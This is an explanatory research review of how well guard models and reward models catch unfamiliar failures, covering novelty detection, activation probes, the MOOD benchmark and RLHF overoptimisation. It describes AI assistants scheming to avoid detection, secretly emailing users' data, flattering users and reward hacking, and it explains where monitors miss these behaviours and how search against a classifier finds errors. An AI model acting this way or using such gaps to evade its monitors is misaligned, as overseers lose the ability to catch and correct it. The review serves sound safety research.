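### Can detection be learned from familiar data alone?

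A theoretical result explains why no method works everywhere. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues consider a learner that gets $n$ familiar examples and must produce a rule $\mathbf{A}(S)$ for recognising unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if the rule's expected risk approaches the lowest risk $R(h)$ that any allowed rule $h$ could achieve:

$$E\big[R(\mathbf{A}(S))\big] - \inf_h R(h) \le \epsilon_n, \qquad \epsilon_n \to 0.$$

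The same $\epsilon_n$ must work for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is impossible if the two distributions in some pairs overlap.

In a simple example, familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar inputs lie between 2 and 3, the best rule accepts everything up to 1. If they lie between 0.9 and 1, the best rule rejects that range. The learner gets the same training data in both cases, so it cannot learn which rule to use, however much data it gets.

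Ruling out overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, because infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of examples. Fang and colleagues show that, for standard fully connected networks and distributions that don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. They also find it learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly in both content and style. They conclude that no single algorithm will work universally.

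Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They drop the requirement that a fixed number of examples suffice in all cases. Detection is then learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. The learner can accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest, which amounts to using nearest-neighbour distance with $k = 1$. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with more examples it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones. Without such a gap, detection is still learnable if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

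In moderation, a gap between harmless and harmful requests is hard to count on, because changing one word can make a harmless request harmful. A distance score depends on the gap between their activations, which feature collapse can close. Covering a space of thousands of dimensions to within $\tau$ could also take more examples than anyone could collect, unless real activations occupy only a small part of it.

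### Useful without being right every time

A distance score may still be useful despite these results. The theorems are about achieving the lowest possible risk in the worst case, while a moderator only needs a better way to choose what to review.

In the running example, the classifier misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful conversations a day. Suppose that 5% of all conversations are unfamiliar, and that the classifier misses 24 of the 50 unfamiliar harmful ones and 76 of the 950 familiar ones. About 49,500 of the unfamiliar conversations get a "safe" verdict. A perfect novelty detector would select exactly these, so its error recall would be 24% and its error precision about 0.05%. Reviewers who checked 9,900 of them at random would find about five missed harmful conversations, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size from all "safe" verdicts. With a less accurate detector,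 reviewers would find fewer, but still more than with random checks as long as misses were more common among the selected conversations than among all "safe" verdicts.

Measuring distance from the training data helps only if the classifier does worse on unfamiliar inputs, which a developer can test. Feng and colleagues found that adding both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to a guard model raised its average recall of harmful conversations by 7 percentage points. No novelty detector could catch the other 76 misses in the example.

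### Probes that learned surface patterns

An activation probe's accuracy can differ greatly between familiar and unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models to separate harmless instructions from harmful prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets. They then tested the probes on two unseen harmful datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench, and an unseen harmless one, Dolly. These are four of the 14 probes, with the harmful dataset used for training in brackets.

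| Probe | Accuracy on familiar data | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught | Dolly prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B (BeaverTailsEval) | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (BeaverTailsEval) | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (ForbiddenQuestions) | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B (ForbiddenQuestions) | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 89.8% |

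Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the probes correctly left most of them unflagged. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

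The training set-up probably contributed to the probes' failure. All the harmless examples came from one dataset and all the harmful ones from another, so a probe could succeed by recognising the source. Wang and colleagues also used at most 500 examples from each dataset, so their results don't show that a probe with large and varied training data would fail as badly. Three of the models could recognise harm, since they classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly when asked directly.

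In a plot of the activations, the unseen datasets formed separate clusters, so a distance score might have flagged many of the harmful prompts that the probes missed. But the harmless "bread" prompts lay among the harmful originals, so their distance scores would probably have been low even though the probes misclassified them. Both inferences are weak because the plot shows only two dimensions.

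Guard models can also ignore important parts of their input. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) tested detectors that check whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a requirement to delete personal data within ninety days. Deleting the rule or swapping it for another left their accuracy unchanged. Some of the guard models never receive the rule, so their accuracy could not have changed. But one guard model that does receive the rule cited the right clause more than 90% of the time, and its verdict still barely changed when a permissive clause replaced the original. If the activations change as little as the verdict, a distance score would also be nearly the same with either clause.

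### "Safe" points among known harmful prompts

If a conversation lies among known harmful examples, one would expect the classifier to flag it. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tested this mathematically on three guard models they had trained themselves, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the final activations for 10,000 toxic prompts and drew boxes around them, aligned with the directions in which the activations vary most. The last step of each classifier multiplies the activations by weights $w_i$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the sum to a probability. In a box with lower limits $l_i$ and upper limits $u_i$, the lowest possible sum is

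$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b.$$

If this sum is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. The sum was never above the threshold, and every set of boxes, for all three classifiers, contained points that the classifier would label safe.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because it is almost unavoidable in a high-dimensional box. The lowest sum occurs at a corner, where every activation is at whichever limit lowers the sum most. With 4,096 independent activations, equal weights and limits four standard deviations from the mean, the sum at that corner is 256 standard deviations below its average. There may be no real prompt near that corner, and Kezins and colleagues cannot turn such a point back into text.

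More direct evidence is that the classifiers missed some of the toxic prompts used to build the boxes, scoring them between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds of 0.37 to 0.80. However, running the classifiers on labelled prompts would also have revealed these misses.

They also fitted normal distributions to the toxic activations and calculated that the classifiers would flag 90% of the distribution for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. On 100 real toxic prompts held out from the same dataset, the classifiers caught 85%, 100% and 86%. The large gaps for Llama and BERT suggest that the fitted distributions describe real prompts poorly, which is also a problem for Mahalanobis distance.

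The boxes excluded many new prompts similar to those they were built from. Kezins and colleagues built a single box for each model from 9,900 toxic prompts. Llama's box contained only 23% of new toxic prompts from the same dataset, compared with 83% for GPT-2's. They attribute this to Llama spreading its representations of harm more widely, but the number of dimensions explains much of it. In any one direction, a new prompt has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the original 9,900. Over 4,096 independent directions, the chance of staying inside every range is only 44%. With 768 directions, as in the smallest GPT-2, it is 86%. A detector that flagged everything outside the Llama box would therefore flag most new prompts even if the traffic had not changed.

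## Which signals catch kinds of failure that the classifier was never trained on?

Outsiders rarely know what a published guard model was trained on, so they can't easily test it on a kind of harm it has never seen. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a restricted dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests these guards on seven kinds of failure that the training data leaves out. Their study is the most direct comparison so far of ensembles, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance on one safety task.

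### Seven unseen failures

The guards were trained on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The familiar test data consists of another 2,160 safe and 784 unsafe conversations of the same kind. The unseen failures are listed below.

| Test set | Conversations | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | The user disguises a harmful request, for example with a simple cipher |
| Missing tools | 1,458 | The assistant claims that a failed function call worked, or calls an irrelevant function |
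| Hidden tool calls | 1,488 | The assistant secretly takes an extra action |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | The assistant writes code with security holes |
| Scheming | 1,006 | The assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan and an intention to avoid detection |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | The assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully |
| Controlling | 1,499 | The assistant subtly steers the user into harmful choices |

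Some of these failures are very hard to spot. In one example of a hidden tool call, the user asks whether 17 is prime. The assistant sends an email with the user's conversation log and profile attached, then checks the number and correctly answers yes.

To check that the failures were new, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the guards' training conversations for each one. It found most of them in less than 1.5% of the conversations, but jailbreaks in 2.9% and controlling behaviour in 7.8%. They attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes. Still, controlling behaviour is probably the least novel of the seven failures, since an ordinary guard already catches most of it.

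Every method gets a threshold that flags 1% of the familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of the 2,160. With so few conversations above the threshold, the true false positive rate could be from about 0.6% to 1.4%.

### Results for one model

The main results use guards fine-tuned from Gemma 2 9B, Google's 9-billion-parameter language model. The ensemble's score is the highest of five guards' scores. Feng and colleagues instead added perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to the score of a single guard, using the weight $\lambda$ described earlier. For the last column, they averaged the two scores after normalising them.

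| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Guard alone | Five guards | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
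| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average without familiar harm | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages include kinds of harm the guard was trained on, so they overstate how well every method catches unseen failures. Excluding the familiar kinds lowers the averages by about 7 points but doesn't change how the methods rank. Calibration has no separate column because temperature scaling would not change the guard's recall at a 1% false positive rate.

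Almost all the improvement comes from four of the seven failures. No method in the table exceeds 8.5% on insecure code or on either kind of tool deception. Random scores would flag 1% of these conversations, or about 20 of the 1,998 with insecure code. The guard flagged none, which is worse than chance. It has apparently learned to associate code with safety, much as it could learn to associate function calls with safety.

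This also suggests why adding a distance score helps so little on these failures. A very confident "safe" verdict can cancel out a large distance. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold for the combined score is 3. A distance of 80 adds 8 to the score of a deceptive function call, but if the guard's logit is −9, the total is −1 and the conversation passes. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) avoids this by flagging any input whose distance from both the safe and the unsafe training examples exceeds a threshold, whatever the guard's verdict. But a separate alarm like this needs its own share of the allowed false positives.

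### The ensemble was not a direct test of disagreement

Feng and colleagues attribute the ensemble's poor result to high correlation between its members' scores, which made it behave much like a single guard. They fine-tuned all five members from one pretrained model, which Gleave and Irving suspected made reward models too similar. With guards based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, the ensemble caught slightly more unseen failures than one guard did, 25.8% on average compared with 24.0%.

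However, the highest score is a poor measure of disagreement, and it can miss cases where one guard's score is much higher than the rest. If four guards score a conversation at 0.02 and the fifth scores it at 0.30, the maximum of 0.30 may be well below a threshold that only 1% of safe conversations exceed. The spread of the five scores might still be unusually wide for a conversation that most of the guards score as safe.

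The published results, including the appendices, contain no figures for variance or mutual information. The ensemble also replaced the single guard's score, whereas perplexity and distance supplemented it. A fairer comparison would add the variance of the five scores to one guard's score and choose the weight by the same rule. This would require no new training. The high correlation makes a large improvement unlikely, but a small spread can still be informative if it is consistently wider on harmful conversations the guard misses than on safe ones.

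### Why perplexity and distance help with different failures

Perplexity raised recall on sycophancy by 8.7 points, compared with 3.9 for distance. Flattery runs through a whole reply, so a model trained on ordinary safe conversations assigns low probability to many of the reply's tokens. Tool deception produces few such tokens, and averaging over the conversation dilutes their effect. In one example, the user asks the assistant to order a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, but hardly any individual token is unusual.

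Combining Mahalanobis distance with perplexity can also dilute a useful score. Mahalanobis distance raised recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 8.5%, but averaging it with perplexity lowered recall to 2.2%. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) converts both scores to percentiles before averaging them, because their scales and distributions differ. That would stop one score from dominating because its numbers are larger, but an uninformative score would still dilute an informative one.

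To understand the distance score, Feng and colleagues reduced the activations of a guard based on Qwen2.5 32B to their main directions of variation and plotted 200 conversations from each test set. The familiar conversations lay mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay along this line, so the distance score added relatively little for them. Feng and colleagues attribute this to feature collapse.

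Tool deception and insecure code lay farther from the line, and the distance signal brought the largest relative gains in recall there. These gains are less impressive in absolute terms. Recall on insecure code rose from zero to only 3.2%, while it rose by 22 points on jailbreaks, from 32.0% to 54.2%, and by 19 points on scheming.

The benefit of distance also depends heavily on which activations the developer uses. The 38.1% average for unseen failures comes from the guard's activations at the last token. Averaging the activations over all tokens gives 31.9%, barely above the guard alone (31.3%), and taking each activation's maximum over the tokens gives 33.4%. Activations from the pretrained model give 32.0% to 32.7%, depending on how the developer combines them.

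A good reason to prefer the last token is that the guard's output layer reads only that token's activations. But Feng and colleagues compared the options on the same unseen failures that they report in the main results. They did not use these failures to choose $\lambda$, but they may have used them to choose the last token, so the main result may be somewhat optimistic.

### A tighter false positive budget

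The appendices repeat the comparison at false positive rates of 0.5% and 2%. The averages below again include familiar harm.

| False positive rate | Guard alone | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 36.0% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 2% | 44.1% | 48.2% | 56.3% | 50.2% |

Mahalanobis distance adds 12 points at a 2% false-positive rate but only about 1 point at 0.5%. The exact values are uncertain, partly because only 11 safe conversations lie above the 0.5% threshold. The same appendix gives slightly different figures from the main results for the two distance methods at 1%. The smaller gain at 0.5% still matters because real services may need much lower false-positive rates. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic were allowed to flag only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. On MOOD, that would be about two safe conversations,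 too few to set a threshold reliably.

### The cost of flagging whatever is unfamiliar

The 1% budget covers only familiar conversations. MOOD measures false alarms on unfamiliar ones with its 500 harmless conversations in Swahili.

| Method | Unseen failures caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Five guards | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
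| Guard + Mahalanobis | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 39.2% | 97.8% |

With Mahalanobis distance, the system flagged nearly every Swahili conversation, including knock-knock jokes, but missed more than 90% of the hidden tool calls. If 5,000 of the million daily conversations in the running example were harmless and in a language missing from the training data, the system would flag about 4,900 of them. That would add about 50% to the roughly 10,000 false alarms already in the budget.

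Adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance reduced the false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6%, without lowering average recall on MOOD. It may seem odd that so few examples can have such an effect. If all $k$ new examples lie far from the mean in roughly the same direction, they increase the variance in that direction, and Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance. For a squared distance of $D^2$ before the change and $n$ training conversations in total, the new value is approximately

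$$D_{\text{new}}^2 = \frac{D^2}{1 + (k/n)D^2}.$$

For instance, with $n$ = 40,000 and $k$ = 20, a squared distance of 20,000 drops to about 1,800. The new value can't exceed $n/k$, which is 2,000 here, however large the original was.

The repair takes little work, but it helps only with harmless traffic that the developer has already noticed and checked. It also makes harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar, so the guard itself would have to detect them. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so it does not test whether the guard can.

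Feng and colleagues also asked a language model how certain it was that a conversation followed a written set of rules. They had trained it on general instructions without specialised safety data. Adding its stated uncertainty to the guard's score raised average recall on unseen failures to 34.0%, less than distance did, but flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. It raised recall on hidden tool calls to 9.7%, slightly more than distance did. But the method was unreliable at other model sizes, and it slightly reduced average recall for the smallest Qwen model.

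### More parameters or more varied training data?

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiments with three sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen2.5. They also trained broader guards on the original data plus six of the seven new failures, and tested each guard on the failure left out. The table gives average recall on the seven failures, again excluding familiar harm.

| Base model | Guard alone | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both | Broader training |
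|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21% | 27% | 25% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31% | 36% | 38% | 39% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 33% | 33% | 36% | 33% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21% | 25% | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24% | 28% | 31% | 32% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28% | 35% | 37% | 37% | 42% |

Feng and colleagues emphasise that the smallest Qwen guard with both extra scores does at least as well as a guard about 20 times its size that uses neither. This saves a lot of compute, even though perplexity requires a second model. The result does not hold for Gemma, where the 2-billion-parameter guard with both scores catches 27% and the largest guard alone catches 33%. Adding both scores barely improves the largest Gemma guard. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained this model poorly, because they used the same settings for every size.

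Larger guards were no better at recognising the hardest failures. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen guard caught 0.6% of the conversations with missing tools and none of the hidden tool calls or insecure code. Making a guard larger would probably not, by itself, remove a misleading association that the training data supports.

For all six models, broader training raised the average more than the extra scores did. Some of this is because the test sets resemble each other. For example, a guard that has seen one kind of tool deception has an advantage on the other. To allow for this, Feng and colleagues also trained separate guards that each saw one additional failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six relevant guards flagged it. They reason that if one guard trained on all six failures beats this combination, the variety itself must have helped.

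For Gemma 2 9B, the single guard was clearly better on scheming (82% compared with 58%) and hidden tool calls (41% compared with 24%). It was worse on jailbreaks (61% compared with 69%), and the two differed by less than 3 points on the other four failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard, because each of the six separate guards can flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%. At an equal false positive rate, the benefit of varied data might look larger.

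Broader training and distance seem to help with different failures. With broader training, the same Gemma model had a recall of 82% on scheming and 61% on jailbreaks. With both extra scores instead, it had 51% and 70%. Feng and colleagues give no results for a broadly trained guard with the extra scores added, so it is unclear how much combining them would help. Broader training needs labelled examples of many failures, whereas the extra scores need only safe conversations. Neither method helped much with insecure code, where the best result for a broadly trained guard was 10%.

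### Do published guard models have the same gaps?

Companies train their guards on far more kinds of harm than Feng and colleagues did, so MOOD may overstate how often such guards miss new failures. *AgentHazard* (2026) suggests that these guards still have large gaps. It splits harmful tasks for agents that operate computers into steps, many of which look harmless individually. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of the tasks when given only the first step and 27% when given all the steps. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, flagged between 15% and 17% when given all the steps. *AgentHazard* interprets these similar rates as a sign that training data matters more than the size of the guard.

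These rates are not directly comparable with the recall figures from MOOD, because they are not reported at a fixed false positive rate. The guards also saw only the instructions, not the agent's actions, so the evidence of harm may have been missing for some tasks.

Harmful prompts on a new topic can be much easier for a classifier to catch than a new form of harm. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) withheld four topics from a guard's training data. The guard did about as well on three of them as it did after full training, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2%. The unseen requests were still ordinary harmful prompts, and a guard can recognise many of those by what they have in common with other harmful prompts. Those common features don't help it notice a different form of harm, such as an assistant secretly sending an email.

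### Evidence from related comparisons

No one seems to have published a replication of MOOD yet. Other recent benchmarks address related problems. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably language models detect misbehaviour in 3,010 examples, and *MAADBench* (2026) covers failed actions in multi-agent systems.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) reached a similarly mixed conclusion about distance in an earlier study of monitoring, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned another. They then fitted detectors to the activations from easy questions that the models answered normally, and tested whether the detectors could recognise use of the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

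| Average AUROC | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 82% | 74% |
| Local outlier factor | 85% | 76% |

The local outlier factor compares the density of training examples around an input with the density around its neighbours. Both detectors were clearly better than chance, but an AUROC of 82% is less useful for moderation than it sounds. If the normal and anomalous scores were normally distributed with equal variance, that AUROC would correspond to a recall of only about 15% at a 1% false positive rate.

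Performance also varied greatly between tasks. The average AUROC across detectors for Llama was 93% on addition and 49%, no better than chance, on questions about city populations. Using a wider range of names made detection harder on nearly every task, which suggests that the detectors had partly been recognising the names in the prompts rather than the faulty reasoning.

Trying a different formula on the same activations rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, the performance of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, and the two failed in the same places. Its correlation with the performance of a detector that estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the answer was lower, at 0.60. That detector sometimes worked modestly where activations were no use, but simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve the results.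 Feng and colleagues acknowledge that MOOD covers only a few detectors, but the results from Johnston and colleagues suggest that adding more formulas for the same activations might not change MOOD's findings much.

Distance can also be worse than confidence at detecting errors on familiar inputs. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compared the two on an image classifier with 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Confidence separated the classifier's errors from its correct labels with an AUROC of 92%, compared with 82% for a simple distance score. Adding distance to confidence and entropy reduced their combined AUROC from 92% to 88%. The comparison covered only one network and used a cruder measure than full Mahalanobis distance, but the result supports the rule that $\lambda$ must not reduce recall on familiar harm.

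## Do the signals hold when something is optimised against them?

The inputs that a safety classifier receives can depend on its scores. A developer may generate many replies and keep the one that scores best, or train a chatbot to write replies that score well. A user may rewrite a request until it passes. Each of these is a search for a good score, and one way to get one is to find an input that the classifier gets wrong.

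### Why search finds errors that random tests miss

Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one reply in 10,000. A test on 1,000 random replies has only a 10% chance of containing such a reply. But if a developer generates 1,000 replies to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, that reply will be an overrated one on about 10% of prompts, almost 1,000 times the rate among random replies.

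The same problem arises when a service regenerates a reply until its guard model passes it. If every draft is harmful and the guard has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, a harmful reply has a 65% chance of getting through within ten drafts.

Training goes further because it changes what the chatbot writes. Each update makes high-scoring replies more likely, so a kind of reply the original chatbot almost never wrote can become its usual answer. A random sample of the original chatbot's replies would probably contain none of that kind.

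A person attacking the classifier has the most freedom, because they can write any input, learn from each refusal, and reuse whatever works. Ordinary users have no reason to write such inputs, so a sample of ordinary traffic is a poor test of how the signals handle them.

### Choosing the best of many replies

Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how far selection inflates an ensemble's mean score. A developer generates $K$ replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest mean score. The overstatement is the amount by which that score exceeds the right one. On average,

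$$\text{overstatement} \le b + \sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

where $b$ is an error that is the same for every reply to the prompt. It doesn't affect which reply wins, so we can set it to zero here. The rest of the error must average zero over the replies, and its tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. The replies need not be independent.

The proof is short. Write $z_k$ for the error on reply $k$. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error, and for any positive $\lambda$, $e^{\lambda \max z_k}$ is at most the sum of the $K$ terms $e^{\lambda z_k}$. Under the assumption about tails, each term averages at most $e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$. Taking logarithms gives

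$$E[\max z_k] \le \frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2},$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$.

The table applies this to the five-member ensembles from the section on shared errors.

| | Single model | Five members, correlation 0.8 | Five members, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance $v$ | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
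| Limit for $K$ = 10 | 2.15 | 1.97 | 0.96 |
| Limit for $K$ = 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.41 | 1.66 |

Five members with highly correlated errors lower the limit by only 8%, while five with independent errors more than halve it.

The actual overstatement is usually smaller than the limit. If the right scores have a variance of 1 across replies, and both the scores and the errors are normal and independent, the expected overstatement at $K$ = 1,000 is about 2.0 for the correlated ensemble and 0.6 for the independent one. In simulations of this kind with up to 32 replies, Afrin and Shihab found that the overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit.

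In this normal case, searching more candidates still finds better replies, although the winner's estimated score becomes less reliable. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's true score averages 2.4 standard deviations above the mean for the correlated ensemble and 3.0 for the independent one. If the true score falls as the search grows, there must be another cause, such as rare but extreme overestimates.

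Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models, using two small language models to write 32 replies to each prompt. Going from one reward model to four cut the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The gap in quality between the chosen reply and the best available one shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45 respectively. These figures could partly reflect which reward models were in the group of four.

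A second test avoids this problem by using every combination of five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The mean of all five chose a correct answer on 10.0% of the 120 test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single models did on average. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 37% of the problems. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, gave 10.8%, which is one more problem than the mean. This is negligible evidence that either rule is better than the plain mean, but the model that wrote the answers was so weak that the test could have missed a modest benefit.

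### Training against the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a chatbot to write replies that a reward model scores highly. Most versions also subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the chatbot's output probabilities move away from their starting values, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking, the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the replies falls.

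The limit for selection does not carry over to this setting. Afrin and Shihab extend the limit to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors in the scores still average zero and have light tails, whatever the search has already found. A chatbot that has learned which replies the reward model overrates breaks that condition.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether ensembles prevent overoptimisation. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of replies, then trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on those labels. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The five models differed only in the random initial weights of their final layer and the order of their training data.

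Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 replies, the ensembles improved the final score from the large model, compared with single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the other two, more cautious rules did not.

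In training, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably.

Disagreement was a useful warning in this experiment. With flipped labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the chatbot trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% when the score included the variance penalty. Without the penalty, the chatbot had apparently moved towards replies that only some members overrated. However, the set-up favours ensembles because the large model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the labels contained random mistakes but no systematic ones.

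In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy into five reward models. The 25 models of each size were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two of the largest each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not.

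Ensembles also worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, then compared the chosen summary with one written without selection. A still larger reward model rated the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had made the choice, 87.3% when five from the same pretraining run had, and 90.0% when five from different runs had. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that ensemble members are too similar when they share a pretrained model.

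The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for summaries after RLHF with the smallest reward models. A lower KL weight lets the summariser move further from its starting point.

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.03 | KL weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Five, same pretraining, mean | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Five, same pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | −0.36 | −0.39 | −1.19 |
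| Five, different pretraining, mean | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Five, different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.96 |

The values in every row collapse at the lowest KL weight. Varied pretraining reduces the collapse much more than subtracting the standard deviation does, and the subtraction makes it slightly worse for the most varied ensemble.

With larger reward models, the ensembles from different pretraining runs showed no such decline. But the model that judged these results had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could make the same errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they found more reward hacking.

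### Faults that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific ways RLHF changed the models' outputs. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When they trained a model to summarise news accurately, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

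The same habits appeared whether the reward came from one member or from the whole ensemble. All the members gave these habits high scores, so there was little disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves replies away from the region where the members disagree and into regions where they all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Penalising disagreement may direct the search towards faults that all ensemble members share, because it removes the benefit of fooling one member but not the benefit of fooling all of them. After long training, a high score with low disagreement could therefore be weaker evidence of quality than it was at the start.

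### Uncertainty penalties since 2023

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules that Coste and colleagues used are versions of one formula. For $K$ members with scores $r_i$, the cautious reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

As $\beta$ grows, this approaches the mean score, and as $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

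Suppose four ensemble members score a reply at 3 and a fifth scores it at 0. The mean is 2.4 and the sample variance is 1.8. At $\beta = 1$, the exact formula gives 1.43 and the variance rule gives 1.50. At $\beta = 0.2$, the exact formula gives 0.32, but the variance rule gives −2.1, well below the lowest score. If all five members score the reply at 3, both formulas give 3 for every $\beta$, whether or not that score is correct.

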